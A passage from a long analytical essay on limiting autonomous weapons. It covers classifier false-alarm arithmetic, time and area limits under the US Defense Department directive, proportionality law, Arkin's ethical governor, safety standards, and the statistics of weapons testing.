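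Where the boundary goes also matters. Suppose ten tanks stay in the area throughout. The classifier flags 95% of targets, so the full search yields 9.5 correct flags on average, along with the four false ones. If the tanks are spread evenly, searching a tenth of the area for the same four hours yields 0.95 correct flags and 0.4 false ones, so there are fewer mistakes but they make up the same proportion of the attacks. If a scout knows that all ten tanks are inside those four square kilometres, a half-hour search yields 9.5 correct flags and about 0.2 false ones. Drawing a smaller boundary at random therefore only reduces the size of the attack, and making the attack more accurate requires good intelligence about where the targets are.

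The formula assumes that the drones examine each vehicle once, but a circling drone may see the same tractor ten times. If each look carried an independent 1% chance of error, the chance of at least one error would rise to nearly 10%. The increase is usually smaller, because whatever made the tractor look harmless on the first pass will still be there on the second. For the same reason, a tractor that looks like a tank on the first pass will usually look like one on later passes too.

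### Mistakes with a common cause

The expected value of four false alarms per search is a poor guide to the worst case. If the classifier's errors on the 400 vehicles are independent, more than ten false alarms will occur in fewer than one search in 300. Suppose instead that the classifier makes no errors in 99 searches out of 100, but in the hundredth a fault makes it flag all 400 harmless vehicles. The false-alarm rate is still 1% and the average is still four per search, but in that hundredth search the drones will go on attacking until they run out of warheads.

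Test results that give only the average rate can't distinguish these cases, and there are good reasons to worry about the second. All the drones in a swarm may run the same software and so share the same flaws. An enemy who finds a pattern that fools one drone could then use it on the rest. The ICRC lists hacking, spoofing and unforeseen interactions with other weapons, including the enemy's, among the dangers of using autonomous weapons in war. It adds that complex swarms may behave in ways that nobody designed.

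Limits on area and time help less here. In the half-hour search of four square kilometres, the same fault would still flag all 22 or so harmless vehicles, and a swarm could attack them within minutes. A cap of three engagements would limit the loss to three. The cap has to apply to the whole swarm, since twenty drones with permission for one attack each can make twenty mistakes. Someone also has to check what the first three hit before allowing more, because renewing permission by reflex would only briefly delay further attacks.

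The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which the ICRC cites, provides a precedent. The treaty exempts a weapon from its ban only if, among other conditions, it carries fewer than ten submunitions, and each of them seeks out a single target object and can self-destruct and self-deactivate. The drafters limited the number of submunitions rather than relying only on the accuracy of each one.

### When a weapon can't keep within its limits

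Under the U.S. Department of Defense directive, an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area "consistent with commander and operator intentions", and within other relevant constraints. If it can't, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement". For weapons that need senior review, officials must verify before development begins that the design follows this rule.

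The clause sets no maximum area or duration. If a commander intends a week-long search of a whole province, a weapon that stays within that area and time complies. The ICRC's limits would bind the commander as well as the weapon.

Suppose jamming cuts the brigade's link to one of its drones. If the drone has run past its time or left its area, it can't get operator input, so the clause requires it to terminate the engagement. If it is still within its limits, the clause doesn't apply, because losing contact alone doesn't require it to stop. An autonomous weapon may then continue to select and attack targets until its time is up, but a semi-autonomous weapon may attack only what an operator has already selected. The directive's 2012 version stated this explicitly for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms. The 2023 version omits that statement, so readers have to infer the rule from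 the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon.

Some operator-supervised weapons are exempt from senior review because an operator can halt them, but jamming takes that ability away. A jammed weapon still counts as operator-supervised, because the definition depends only on whether it was designed to let an operator halt it. The directive lists degraded communications and jamming among the causes of "failure" and requires developers to minimise the consequences of failures. A reviewer could reasonably use this to insist that a supervised weapon hold its fire when it loses contact with its operator, but the text doesn't compel that.

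A 1907 Hague convention, which the ICRC also cites as a precedent, set a firmer limit for sea mines. It prohibited floating contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour after the person who laid them lost control of them. A drone could similarly disarm itself after five minutes without a signal, but an enemy could then disarm it by jamming the signal for that long.

The directive also doesn't say what terminating involves. A circling drone might fly home or ditch in a field, while a missile seconds from impact can at most swerve. Jamming may also leave a drone unable to determine its position. On a cautious reading, a weapon in that state is "unable" to keep to its area and has to stop, since otherwise a navigation failure would remove the geographic limit.

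### A formation that scatters

A sensible limit can quickly go out of date. In the scattered-tanks example from Just Security, aerial reconnaissance saw the formation 20 minutes before the brigade launched the drones. If a tank can cover 30 kilometres in an hour, each one could be up to ten kilometres from its reported position at launch, within a circle of about 314 square kilometres. At the traffic density of the earlier example, that circle holds around 1,570 other vehicles, enough for about 16 false alarms, and it keeps growing while the drones are in the air. A circle large enough to be sure of including the tanks would cause far too many false alarms with this classifier, but a one-kilometre circle may no longer contain any tanks.

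It isn't clear what the terminate-or-ask clause requires here. The drones can still attack within the time and area they were given, so on a narrow reading they need not terminate or ask. But the clause also covers other "operational constraints" that match the commander's intentions. A commander who ordered an attack on a formation arguably meant the tanks to be together, in which case the drones can no longer carry out that order.

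The commander can avoid the problem by writing the condition into the order. The order might set a one-kilometre circle, a deadline and an extra criterion, such as at least five tanks within 500 metres of one another. If the tanks have scattered, the drones contact the operator, who can look at the images and select tanks one at a time, so the drones remain semi-autonomous weapons. If they cannot reach the operator, they leave and the tanks escape. An enemy who learns of the rule will scatter its tanks when it hears a drone, although scattered tanks are less useful in an attack.

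### Limits that rest on policy or settings

Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out a whole attack by themselves, but an operator makes the final decision on each target. Just Security also describes the Switchblade 600, an exploding drone made by the American company AeroVironment. Earlier versions could pursue a selected target after losing their data link, but operators still largely piloted them and gave up control only for the final dive. The restraint on the Altius matters more, because without it the drone might choose its own target, while the Switchblade would still have been chasing one that a person had chosen. The public evidence is thin, and for the Altius it comes largely from the manufacturer.

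How long such restraint lasts depends on whether hardware, software or an order imposes it. Someone has to rebuild a drone to give it more flying time or more warheads. A software setting takes minutes to change, though engineers can require a second person's key and log every change. An order lasts until someone issues another. The directive asks for anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity, which keep out intruders but don't stop a commander with the authority to change the setting.

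The policy behind the settings can change too. When the Pentagon issued the current directive, its official Michael Horowitz said it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. Read literally, the waiver leaves the terminate-or-ask rule in force but removes the reviewers' check that a weapon obeys it. The June 2026 memorandum that ordered a new version of the directive also requires a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defense secretary that a hasty update could weaken safeguards. He named geographic limits and the ability to terminate among the directive's protections (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026).

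KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's 2021 responsible-AI principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The office that helps teach the principles had filled three of its ten posts. The sample is small, some projects were at an early stage, and the principles come from a memo, which the review's director distinguished from a department instruction. A directive carries more weight than a memo. Still, a limit that depends on people knowing about it and checking it will weaken if nobody has the job of doing so.

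### Speed and reach

Tight limits make autonomous weapons less useful to soldiers. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. He was announcing a new command for autonomous warfare, not discussing restraint limits, but the same complaint applies to them. A drone that must ask permission to fire is useless where jamming is constant. A cap on engagements can run out in the middle of a mass attack. The Harpy is effective partly because it can circle for hours, and a radar crew who knew it had to leave after 30 minutes would switch off their radar until then.

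The part of the objection about speed is easier to answer, because a limit on area doesn't slow a weapon down inside that area. A ship's Phalanx gun fires faster than any person could approve, yet it covers only the space around the ship, and the crew can turn off its automatic mode when the danger passes. Some advocates of limits go further, and Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* suggests that designers may need to build autonomous weapons to work at human speed. Following that advice would be fatal for a ship under missile attack, but it is reasonable for a drone hunting parked tanks, where waiting a minute for an answer often does little harm.

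An army that sets loose limits on a weapon can also lose the use of it. SIPRI (2020) noted that unpredictable consequences raise concerns about military effectiveness as well as law and ethics. After the second Patriot shoot-down, commanders restricted the system so severely that it effectively played no further part in the war. Gallego warns that an accident could lead allies to restrict American bases and overflights, and that an adversary might provoke an accident for this purpose.

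Reach is the harder problem. The formula gives part of the answer by showing that the same limits needn't apply everywhere. Over open sea or empty desert, almost no harmless objects will match a target profile as narrow as a military radar signal, so a nine-hour search may add almost no risk. A flat 30-minute rule would waste the weapon there. Where tanks are moving through farmland under heavy jamming, the brigade can't have both a long search and few wrong attacks, whatever settings it chooses. Tight limits will let some tanks through, and those tanks may kill the brigade's own soldiers. The commander has to decide before launch how much of that risk to accept to spare the people on the tractors.

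## Legal tests for an attack, and which of them a machine can apply

A commander who decides before launch how much risk the people on the tractors may bear is making a partly legal judgement, because the law forbids attacks expected to cause "excessive" civilian harm. No sensor can measure whether harm is excessive. Other duties, such as not attacking a dam, are much easier to program. A distinction in legal theory explains much of this difference.

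### Rules and standards

A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a rule, while a ban on driving too fast for the conditions is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, whereas a court decides what a standard requires afterwards, when it applies the standard to what someone did. Rules take more work to write because lawmakers have to work out the answers in advance. Standards are harder to apply, both for drivers, who have to guess what a court will think, and for the court. Rules also fit some cases badly, as when a speed limit catches a safe driver on an empty road or allows a dangerous one in fog.

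Humanitarian law contains both rules and standards. The Third Geneva Convention of 1949, for example, requires a captor to advance prisoners ranking below sergeant eight Swiss francs of pay a month, a rule that a computer could easily apply. *Rules and Standards in the Application of International Humanitarian Law* (2008), which cites this provision, argues that humanitarian law has recently moved from rules towards standards. If that is correct, the law has become harder to program into a machine.

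Software can contain only what Kaplow calls rules, because engineers settle before launch what a drone will treat as excessive harm, either in explicit code or through the examples they train it on. The law itself remains a standard, so a court can later find that an attack was unlawful even though the weapon did exactly what its specification required.

### Sorting the duties

The ICRC's text of *Additional Protocol I of 1977* (1977) often combines rules and standards in a single article. Article 56's protection of dams, dykes and nuclear power stations is close to a rule, because an army can mark these sites on a map, load the map into a drone and forbid strikes nearby. But the conditions on that protection are standards. It applies only if an attack may release "dangerous forces" and cause severe civilian losses. A dam also loses its protection if it gives "regular, significant and direct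 support" to military operations outside its normal function and an attack is the only feasible way to end that support.

Engineers can avoid having a drone apply the legal tests for attacking a dam by making every dam permanently off limits. The drone will then pass up some lawful attacks, but the stricter rule is lawful because humanitarian law doesn't oblige anyone to attack. A rule looser than the law would be unlawful. For instance, a drone can't treat a dam's lack of the special sign, three bright orange circles, as permission to fire, because the sign is optional and an unmarked dam keeps its protection.

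| Duty | What software could check | What someone still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Spare dams, dykes and nuclear power stations (Article 56) | The target's position against a list | Whether an exception applies |
| Spare people parachuting from an aircraft in distress (Article 42) | The shape of a parachute | Whether they are escaping or are airborne troops, whom the article does not protect |
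| Spare people who surrender or whose wounds leave them defenceless (Article 41) | Raised hands, a white flag, a body that doesn't move | Whether the person has clearly given up the fight |
| Treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt (Article 50) | A classifier's confidence | How much uncertainty amounts to doubt |
| Take all feasible precautions (Article 57) | The effects of other warheads, angles and times | What is practicable in the circumstances |
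| Refrain from attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm (Articles 51 and 57) | Expected civilian casualties | What the military advantage is worth, and how much harm it can justify |

The 1980 protocol on incendiary weapons defines feasible precautions as those that are "practicable or practically possible", taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. Suppose the brigade could wait ten minutes for a second drone with a better camera. Waiting is probably feasible if the tanks are parked, but perhaps not if they are about to open fire. Software can calculate the delay, but someone has to decide whether a better look at the target is worth the added danger to the infantry.

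### The reasonable commander

The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) tried General Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb corps that besieged Sarajevo, for a campaign of shelling and sniping at civilians. The trial judgment of December 2003, *Case No. IT-98-29-T*, contains a much-cited test of proportionality. The test is whether "a reasonably well-informed person in the circumstances of the actual perpetrator", making reasonable use of the information available, could have expected the attack to cause excessive civilian casualties. Military lawyers usually call this person the "reasonable commander".

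The test depends on what attackers could have known at the time. A commander whose strike kills a family in a cellar has not necessarily broken the law if reasonable enquiries would not have revealed the family. But a commander can't escape blame by leaving a scout's report unread.

With an autonomous weapon, it is less clear what information counts as available. Suppose the drone's camera films three children beside a tank, but the software detects only vehicles and discards the rest. The commander could argue that the information never reached a person, but the better answer is probably that a reasonable commander would not have sent a weapon that discards such information where children might be. Choosing the weapon is part of planning the attack, so the duty to take feasible precautions covers that choice.

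The test also requires the commander to predict what the enemy, the civilians and the warhead will do. If the weapon is autonomous, the commander also has to predict what the software will select, and a commander who has never seen its error rates is not well informed.

The last task is to weigh the expected harm against the advantage. The tribunal set no maximum number of deaths and gave no formula for weighing deaths against advantage. Two reasonable commanders can disagree about the same strike, so engineers can't get a correct threshold from the tribunal's judgment.

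The ICTY similarly interpreted the rule that a person must be considered a civilian in case of doubt. It took the rule to forbid an attack when it is not reasonable, in the attacker's circumstances and with the information available, to believe that the target is a combatant. If any doubt at all made a person a civilian, the rule would forbid almost every attack, since no identification is certain. The judges listed clothing, activity, age and sex among the relevant factors, and applied the same reading to houses, schools and other objects that normally serve civilians.

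A classifier's score is not enough to establish whether a belief is reasonable, because the chance that a flagged vehicle is a target also depends on what else is on the road. Even in the earlier example where that chance was 96%, someone would have to decide whether the remaining 4% counts as doubt, and the tribunal gave no percentage.

### Estimating collateral damage

Armed forces have tried to make the weighing of civilian harm against military advantage more like a rule by standardising parts of it. One result is collateral damage estimation, a routine for predicting what a strike will do to civilians and their property. In outline, analysts draw a circle around the aim point, with a radius that depends on the weapon's blast and accuracy. If a civilian building falls inside the circle, they try a smaller warhead, another fuse or a different angle of approach. If people would still be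 in danger, they estimate how many from the building's size, its use and the time of day.

Suppose a tank is parked beside a block of flats, with 1,000 square metres of floor space inside the circle. The planning tables assume four people per 100 square metres at night and one by day, so the estimate is 40 people at night and ten by day. If the blast would kill or injure a quarter of them, the expected casualties are ten at night and 2.5 by day. A computer can do this calculation faster than an officer, and the result suggests that attacking by day would be a useful precaution.

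However, a 2009 instruction from the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledged that the American version of the method does not account for people who happen to be passing in cars or on foot. The estimate would therefore leave out the farmer on the tractor. The method also doesn't measure the military advantage, which is the other side of the comparison.

Commanders may add a casualty threshold, above which a strike needs a more senior person's approval. Michael Gordon reported in The New York Times in July 2003 that, during the invasion of Iraq, air commanders needed the defense secretary's approval for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. They proposed more than 50 such strikes, and all were approved. The threshold determined who had to decide, but it could not show whether the harm was excessive, since killing one civilian for a trivial gain can be unlawful and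 a strike that kills more than 30 may, in an extreme case, be lawful.

A 2026 article on The Cove, an Australian Army site for professional discussion, proposes a similar check for strikes that AI recommends. A second officer would have to agree to the strike whenever the estimated collateral damage or the probability of civilian harm exceeded a threshold. Each unit would set that threshold, the second officer's rank and the longest acceptable delay.

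A drone without a radio link can't refer a strike to a second officer, so its software has to treat the threshold as a ban on any strike above it. Programmers could wrongly treat every strike below the threshold as lawful, which would turn a rule about approval into permission to kill up to a certain number of civilians.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, went further and tried to program the legal tests themselves. With funding from the US Army Research Office, he and two colleagues built a prototype "ethical governor", named after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe speeds. Arkin's final report on the contract, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, is from September 2009.

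The governor is a separate program between the software that proposes an attack and the controls that carry it out. It runs only while the drone has authorisation to use lethal force, military necessity exists and someone has assumed responsibility. It then works through these steps:

1. It turns sensor readings and mission data into statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a medical facility".
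2. It checks that the certainty of the target's identity is above a threshold set before the mission.
3. It compares the statements with a list of prohibitions drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. If any prohibition applies, it blocks the attack. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, it notifies friendly forces to take a prisoner.
4. It looks for a rule of engagement that requires the attack, such as "Enemy convoys must be engaged". Without one, it holds fire even if the attack would be lawful.
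5. It takes the most effective weapon available and searches for the release position that would destroy the target with the least "carnage". If the damage is still too great for the target's importance, it tries a less effective weapon, and if none is acceptable, it blocks the attack.

The fifth step depends on a table that sets the collateral damage allowed at each level of a target's military necessity, from 1 to 5. At 1, the governor allows an attack only if it predicts no collateral damage. At 2 it allows low damage, at 3 and 4 medium damage, and at 5 high damage. Arkin's team described these values as purely hypothetical, but the top row has a legal flaw. Under it, no amount of civilian harm is excessive for a target rated 5, and the protocol contains no category of target for which that is true.

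The team tested the prototype on a simulated drone carrying four Hellfire missiles and two guided bombs. In the first scenario, enemy soldiers had gathered for a funeral in a cemetery inside the kill zone. The drone's control software proposed an attack, and the governor blocked it because the soldiers were close to a cultural landmark. In the second, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor rejected release positions that would damage either building and found one from which a bomb would spare both but might kill the people in the taxi.

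The logic worked as written in these demonstrations, but the simulation supplied the facts, so they did not test whether a drone could establish those facts itself. The team called accurate target discrimination a "major assumption" of the research. The two scenarios were also made to display the system, so they can't show how often it would fail in battle.

People had already made most of the difficult judgements when they prepared the inputs. Someone has to judge the military advantage to rate the target from 1 to 5, and someone has to decide what is excessive to fill in the table. Someone also has to set the distance that counts as "near" a landmark, and a person had to classify the cemetery as one. In the team's sample data, each weapon's danger radius is twice as large for non-combatants as for combatants. An explosion is equally dangerous to both at the same distance, so the larger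 radius is presumably a safety margin that the designers chose.

Some of these choices are stricter than the law. The protocol forbids acts of hostility directed against important monuments and places of worship, but the governor also blocked attacks on soldiers standing near one. Like putting every dam off limits, this replaces the legal test with a more cautious rule. But the "carnage" figure adds up damage to buildings and casualties among civilians, enemy soldiers and friendly troops, while the legal test of proportionality weighs only harm to civilians and civilian objects against the military advantage. The release position with the lowest total carnage may therefore not be the safest for civilians.

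The governor could still be useful because it would apply its constraints the same way every time and report which one had blocked an attack. Changing the constraints that are based on the laws of war would require special permission from two people. The governor would also search for a less harmful weapon and release position, which is a reasonable way to carry out part of the duty to take precautions. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that military lawyers would receive a message for review afterwards, which he hoped would discourage illegal attacks. Arkin didn't know whether the Pentagon intended to use the design.

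### When the advantage disappears in flight

Suppose three enemy tanks are in a hamlet, preparing to cross a bridge and overrun an infantry company. A family is sheltering in the house next to the tanks. The brigade commander expects a drone strike to cause medium damage, as defined in the governor's table. The tanks rate a 4 on the table's scale because destroying them would save the company, so the strike is acceptable by that measure. The commander launches drones that will take 15 minutes to arrive.

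Six minutes later, the company withdraws and engineers blow up the bridge. The tanks are still military objectives and destroying them has some value, but they no longer threaten the company. The commander would now rate them a 2, and the table allows only low damage for that rating. Under Article 57 of the protocol, "an attack shall be cancelled or suspended" if it becomes apparent that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. If the commander judges the harm excessive, the brigade has to recall the drones or have them wait until the tanks leave the hamlet.

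The drones' sensors can detect no change, so a governor on board would still have the stored rating of 4 and would approve the strike. Headquarters knows about the bridge and can send a new rating or a recall order, but only if the radio works.

The duty is harder to apply if the enemy is jamming the radio. Article 57 doesn't specify to whom the change must become apparent. The commander knows that the strike should stop but cannot stop it, so the legal question becomes what the commander should have done at launch. If a reasonable commander would have foreseen both the jamming and the withdrawal, the feasible precautions probably included an early deadline, or an instruction to hold fire unless headquarters confirmed the attack in the last minute.

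The expected harm can also change. If a bus stops outside the house, the drones may see it when headquarters can't. The commander could have set a rule before launch that the drones abort if they detect more than five people within 100 metres of a tank. This rule is crude, and it would let the tanks escape if soldiers were standing around them, but the drones could apply it within a second, without a radio link.

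### Judging before launch or close to the attack

In November 2012, Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which argued that proportionality requires human judgement in each case and that software could not reproduce this judgement. On this view, a person should weigh each strike once its circumstances are known, usually shortly before impact.

Michael Schmitt, a professor at the US Naval War College, replied in 2013 that the report blurred the distinction between weapons that are unlawful in themselves and unlawful uses of lawful weapons. He doubted that machines would soon be able to assess military advantage on their own. But he thought a commander could set a maximum level of civilian harm for each type of target beforehand, choose it conservatively and adjust it to the situation. *Out of the loop*, a longer article that grew out of the reply,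 develops the same position. The United States has likewise argued in working papers at the UN talks that the law of war binds the people who use a weapon, so the weapon need not make legal judgements itself.

Crootof (2015) argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Proportionality* that the crucial question is how best to regulate the use of autonomous weapons, rather than whether to prohibit them as inherently unlawful. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that critics who think these weapons violate the principle of distinction misunderstand it, define the weapons too broadly and ignore how armed forces are developing and using them.

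The protocol gives Schmitt's side some support. Its duties of precaution fall on those who "plan or decide upon an attack", and planners often make their judgements well before a weapon arrives. A cruise missile may fly for an hour or more, and few lawyers would require someone to repeat the proportionality assessment in the last seconds of flight. But a cruise missile usually flies to a particular building that planners have studied, so the comparison is much weaker for a drone that may find a tank anywhere in a province.

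A person close to the attack may also be unable to judge it well. The article on The Cove describes a hypothetical officer with 90 seconds to approve a strike recommended by AI and a legal adviser with 30 seconds to comment. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. In the bridge case, the people who know most about the military advantage are at headquarters, far from the tanks. Being close helps only if it gives someone current knowledge of both the harm and the advantage, with enough time to compare them.

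*AWS compliance with the ethical principle of proportionality* (2023) offers three ways to make the proportionality judgement in advance. Armed forces could use autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians, or have commanders judge proportionality beforehand for targeted strikes. In conventional wars of attrition, they could give each type of military hardware a "price tag", an acceptable amount of collateral damage. According to the paper, these methods would achieve acceptable compliance in many kinds of combat. Its subject is the ethical principle more than the legal one, but the price tag closely resembles Schmitt's maximum.

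A fixed casualty limit per target is a problem on long missions. Suppose the brigade's drones may cause up to two expected civilian casualties per tank while they search for ten tanks over nine hours. The commander has in effect accepted up to 20 expected casualties in places that nobody has examined. The limit also gives the tenth tank the same value as the first. If the enemy assault collapses after five losses, the drones are still allowed to cause up to ten more expected casualties for a much smaller military gain.

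The commander's judgement also becomes less reliable with time. Suppose there is a 10% chance each hour of a retreat, a ceasefire or some other event that removes most of the advantage. The chance that the original judgement is out of date after t hours is then 1 − 0.9^t, or about 5% after half an hour and 61% by the end of a nine-hour search. Some targets keep their value longer. If the hourly chance were 1% for an air-defence radar, the figure after nine hours would be about 9%.

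Schmitt's advice to set the maximum acceptable civilian harm conservatively helps, but on a long mission it brings him close to his critics' position. To be safe throughout the nine hours, the commander would have to assume the lowest military value a tank might have in that time. A tank abandoned without fuel may be worth almost nothing, so that maximum falls almost to zero. The rule then becomes much like the ICRC's recommendation to use autonomous weapons only where civilians are absent.

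The two sides differ more over short missions, where a commander may know enough to accept some civilian harm before launch. In the bridge case, a judgement made before launch was defensible for about six minutes. For a Harpy searching empty desert for radars, such a judgement might remain defensible for the whole nine-hour flight. Over farmland, the commander would need to make a new decision much sooner, or the brigade's drones would have to spare every tank with a civilian nearby.

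## Testing and safety standards as conditions for release

A commander who decides before launch how much civilian harm to accept has to rely on other people's tests to estimate how often the drones will attack the wrong thing. The test results hold only for similar conditions, so technical standards restrict how the weapon can be used. Officials approve it for the targets, terrain and countermeasures that the testers tried, and using it very differently requires new tests and sometimes a new approval.

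### What the Pentagon's directive requires

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires two kinds of check on every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon. Verification and validation establish that the hardware and software meet their specification and that the specification suits the weapon's purpose. In test and evaluation, testers try out the weapon, first during development and then in realistic operating conditions. They must include an enemy who adapts and uses "realistic and practicable countermeasures", and look for unanticipated behaviour. If the weapon uses AI, they must also confirm that engineers can reprogram it quickly with new data.

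Testing continues after the first operational trials. When developers change the software, they must check that they haven't degraded critical safety features. A new operating state, such as a mode in which the drones keep searching after losing radio contact, needs its own tests.

The directive also requires combatant commanders to use these weapons in ways consistent with their design, testing, certification and approval. Testing therefore limits what a commander may order. If testers have flown the brigade's drones only over desert, sending them over farmland would arguably breach the directive, even if the rules of engagement allowed it.

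A weapon that needed senior policy approval needs it again if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those that officials approved. The directive doesn't define "substantially". Suppose engineers retrain the drones' classifier every week on new footage. No single update changes much, but after a year the classifier may have little in common with the original. The comparison is with the approved weapon, not last week's version, so the small changes should be counted together.

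The waiver for urgent cases covers the senior review but not the testing duties. The directive is less clear about how good the test results have to be. It requires "sufficient confidence" and ties the standard of testing to the potential consequences of an unintended engagement. It also puts a senior official in charge of establishing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", but contains none.

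### The hazard matrix

For system safety, the directive relies on an older military standard, *MIL-STD-882E*, which added software safety techniques. The current version, the Air Force's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), aims to eliminate hazards where possible and minimise the risk from the rest. In a conference talk, also titled *MIL-STD-882E*, Gill (2012) breaks the process into eight steps, from planning and identifying hazards to verifying that the fixes work, accepting the remaining risk and managing it for the rest of the weapon's life.

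Safety engineers grade each hazard by severity and probability. "Catastrophic" includes any accidental death, and "negligible" covers minor injury or damage. The probabilities below are the standard's suggested values for the life of a single item.

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
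| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (less than 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

An official has to accept the remaining risk before the programme exposes anyone to it. A programme manager can accept a medium risk, but only the service's top acquisition executive can accept a high one. The standard also ranks remedies, with designing out the hazard first and warnings, procedures and training last. By that ranking, software that keeps a drone out of a village is better than an order telling the crew to avoid it.

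Suppose each of the brigade's one-way drones has a 1 in 2,000 chance of killing someone through an unintended engagement. The matrix classes this risk as "serious" because its severity is "catastrophic" and its probability is "remote". An army that uses 10,000 such drones should expect five fatal mistakes. But "remote" covers a thousandfold range of probabilities, so the risk would get the same rating whether the expected number of fatal mistakes was nearly 10 or only 0.01. The matrix also puts an error that kills one farmer in the same severity category as one that kills fifty people on a bus. It is useful for deciding who must sign off on a risk, but it is too coarse for a commander to use in deciding whether to launch.

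The standard acknowledges that engineers can seldom estimate the probability of a software failure, so it grades software by how much control it has over dangerous hardware. If software could kill someone before anything could detect the error and intervene, developers have to analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth. Reading the code reveals much less about a trained classifier, because its behaviour depends on millions of numbers learned from examples.

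### Legal review of a new weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The United States hasn't ratified the protocol, but the directive requires legal reviews of new and modified weapons. For weapons that need senior approval, lawyers complete a preliminary review before formal development and a further review before fielding.

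Reviewers check whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether it is indiscriminate by nature, meaning that its users can't direct it at a specific military objective or limit its effects as the law requires. They judge it by its normal or expected use, since almost any lawful weapon could be misused. They can answer most of these questions about a rifle from its design, but for the brigade's drones they need to know how often the software mistakes a tractor for a tank, and where. They can therefore set conditions, such as allowing the drones to be used against tanks in open desert but not in towns.

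Article 36 doesn't prescribe a review method, require publication or provide for any outside check. It also assumes the weapon will stay much as it was when the lawyers reviewed it. If a drone keeps learning in the field, its later behaviour may fall outside the review.

### What a clean test record supports

Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, said he could see a future in which AI determines what to hit, but that people would need confidence that it will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered" (AP, *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans*, 2026). Testers can use statistics to work out how much testing that confidence requires.

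Suppose testers show the drones' classifier n different harmless vehicles and it flags none of them. If its true false-alarm rate is f, the chance of this clean record is (1 − f)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − f)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When f is small, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, and so

f ≈ 3/n.

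After 300 trials without a false alarm, the upper bound on the false-alarm rate is 1%, because a classifier with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of a clean record. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 trials are too few to show it. The last column below applies each bound to the earlier four-hour search, in which the drones examined 400 harmless vehicles.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the false-alarm rate | False alarms in the search at that rate |
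|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 4 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.4 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.04 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 0.0004 |

A system that makes no errors on 300 test vehicles could therefore still make four wrong attacks in one search. If it raises a single false alarm during the tests, the upper bound on its false alarm rate rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of trials, so testers would need about 4,700 trials to support a rate of one in a thousand.

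A good classifier can also fail such a test. One with a true false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, ten times better than required, still has a 26% chance of at least one false alarm in 3,000 trials. Developers will want to make a small fix and try again, which is reasonable if the fix works. If it changes nothing, each new attempt is only another chance to pass by luck. A classifier with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 has about a 5% chance of passing each time, but a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts. Reviewers therefore need to see the failed runs as well.

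### When the test differs from the battlefield

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the situations the weapon will meet. If the classifier handles every image of a given tractor the same way, 3,000 images of ten tractors amount to only ten trials. After ten trials without an error, the exact upper bound on the error rate is 26%.

Learned systems are especially prone to this problem. Engineers can work out what an explicit rule, such as a minimum speed, will do in cases they never tested. A trained classifier may identify thousands of tractors correctly but fail on one with a long pipe on its roof, and nobody can list all such cases beforehand.

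New terrain can bring in a class of objects that the tests left out. Suppose the classifier makes almost no errors on ordinary vehicles but flags 40% of combine harvesters, which were missing from its tests. If harvesters make up 5% of the traffic in August, they alone produce a false-alarm rate of 0.05 × 0.4 = 2%, which is 20 times the 0.1% bound from 3,000 clean trials. More trials on the old mix of vehicles would lower the bound further without revealing the problem.

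Enemies make the inference weaker still, because they choose what the weapon sees. A painted pattern might, for example, make the classifier mistake a lorry for a tank. If the pattern appeared by chance on one lorry in 10,000, a random test would probably miss it. But an enemy who discovered it could paint it on every parked lorry in a town to draw the drones away from real tanks. The average error rate would then be almost irrelevant. Testers can hire people to look for such patterns, but an unsuccessful search shows only that those people found none in the time they had.

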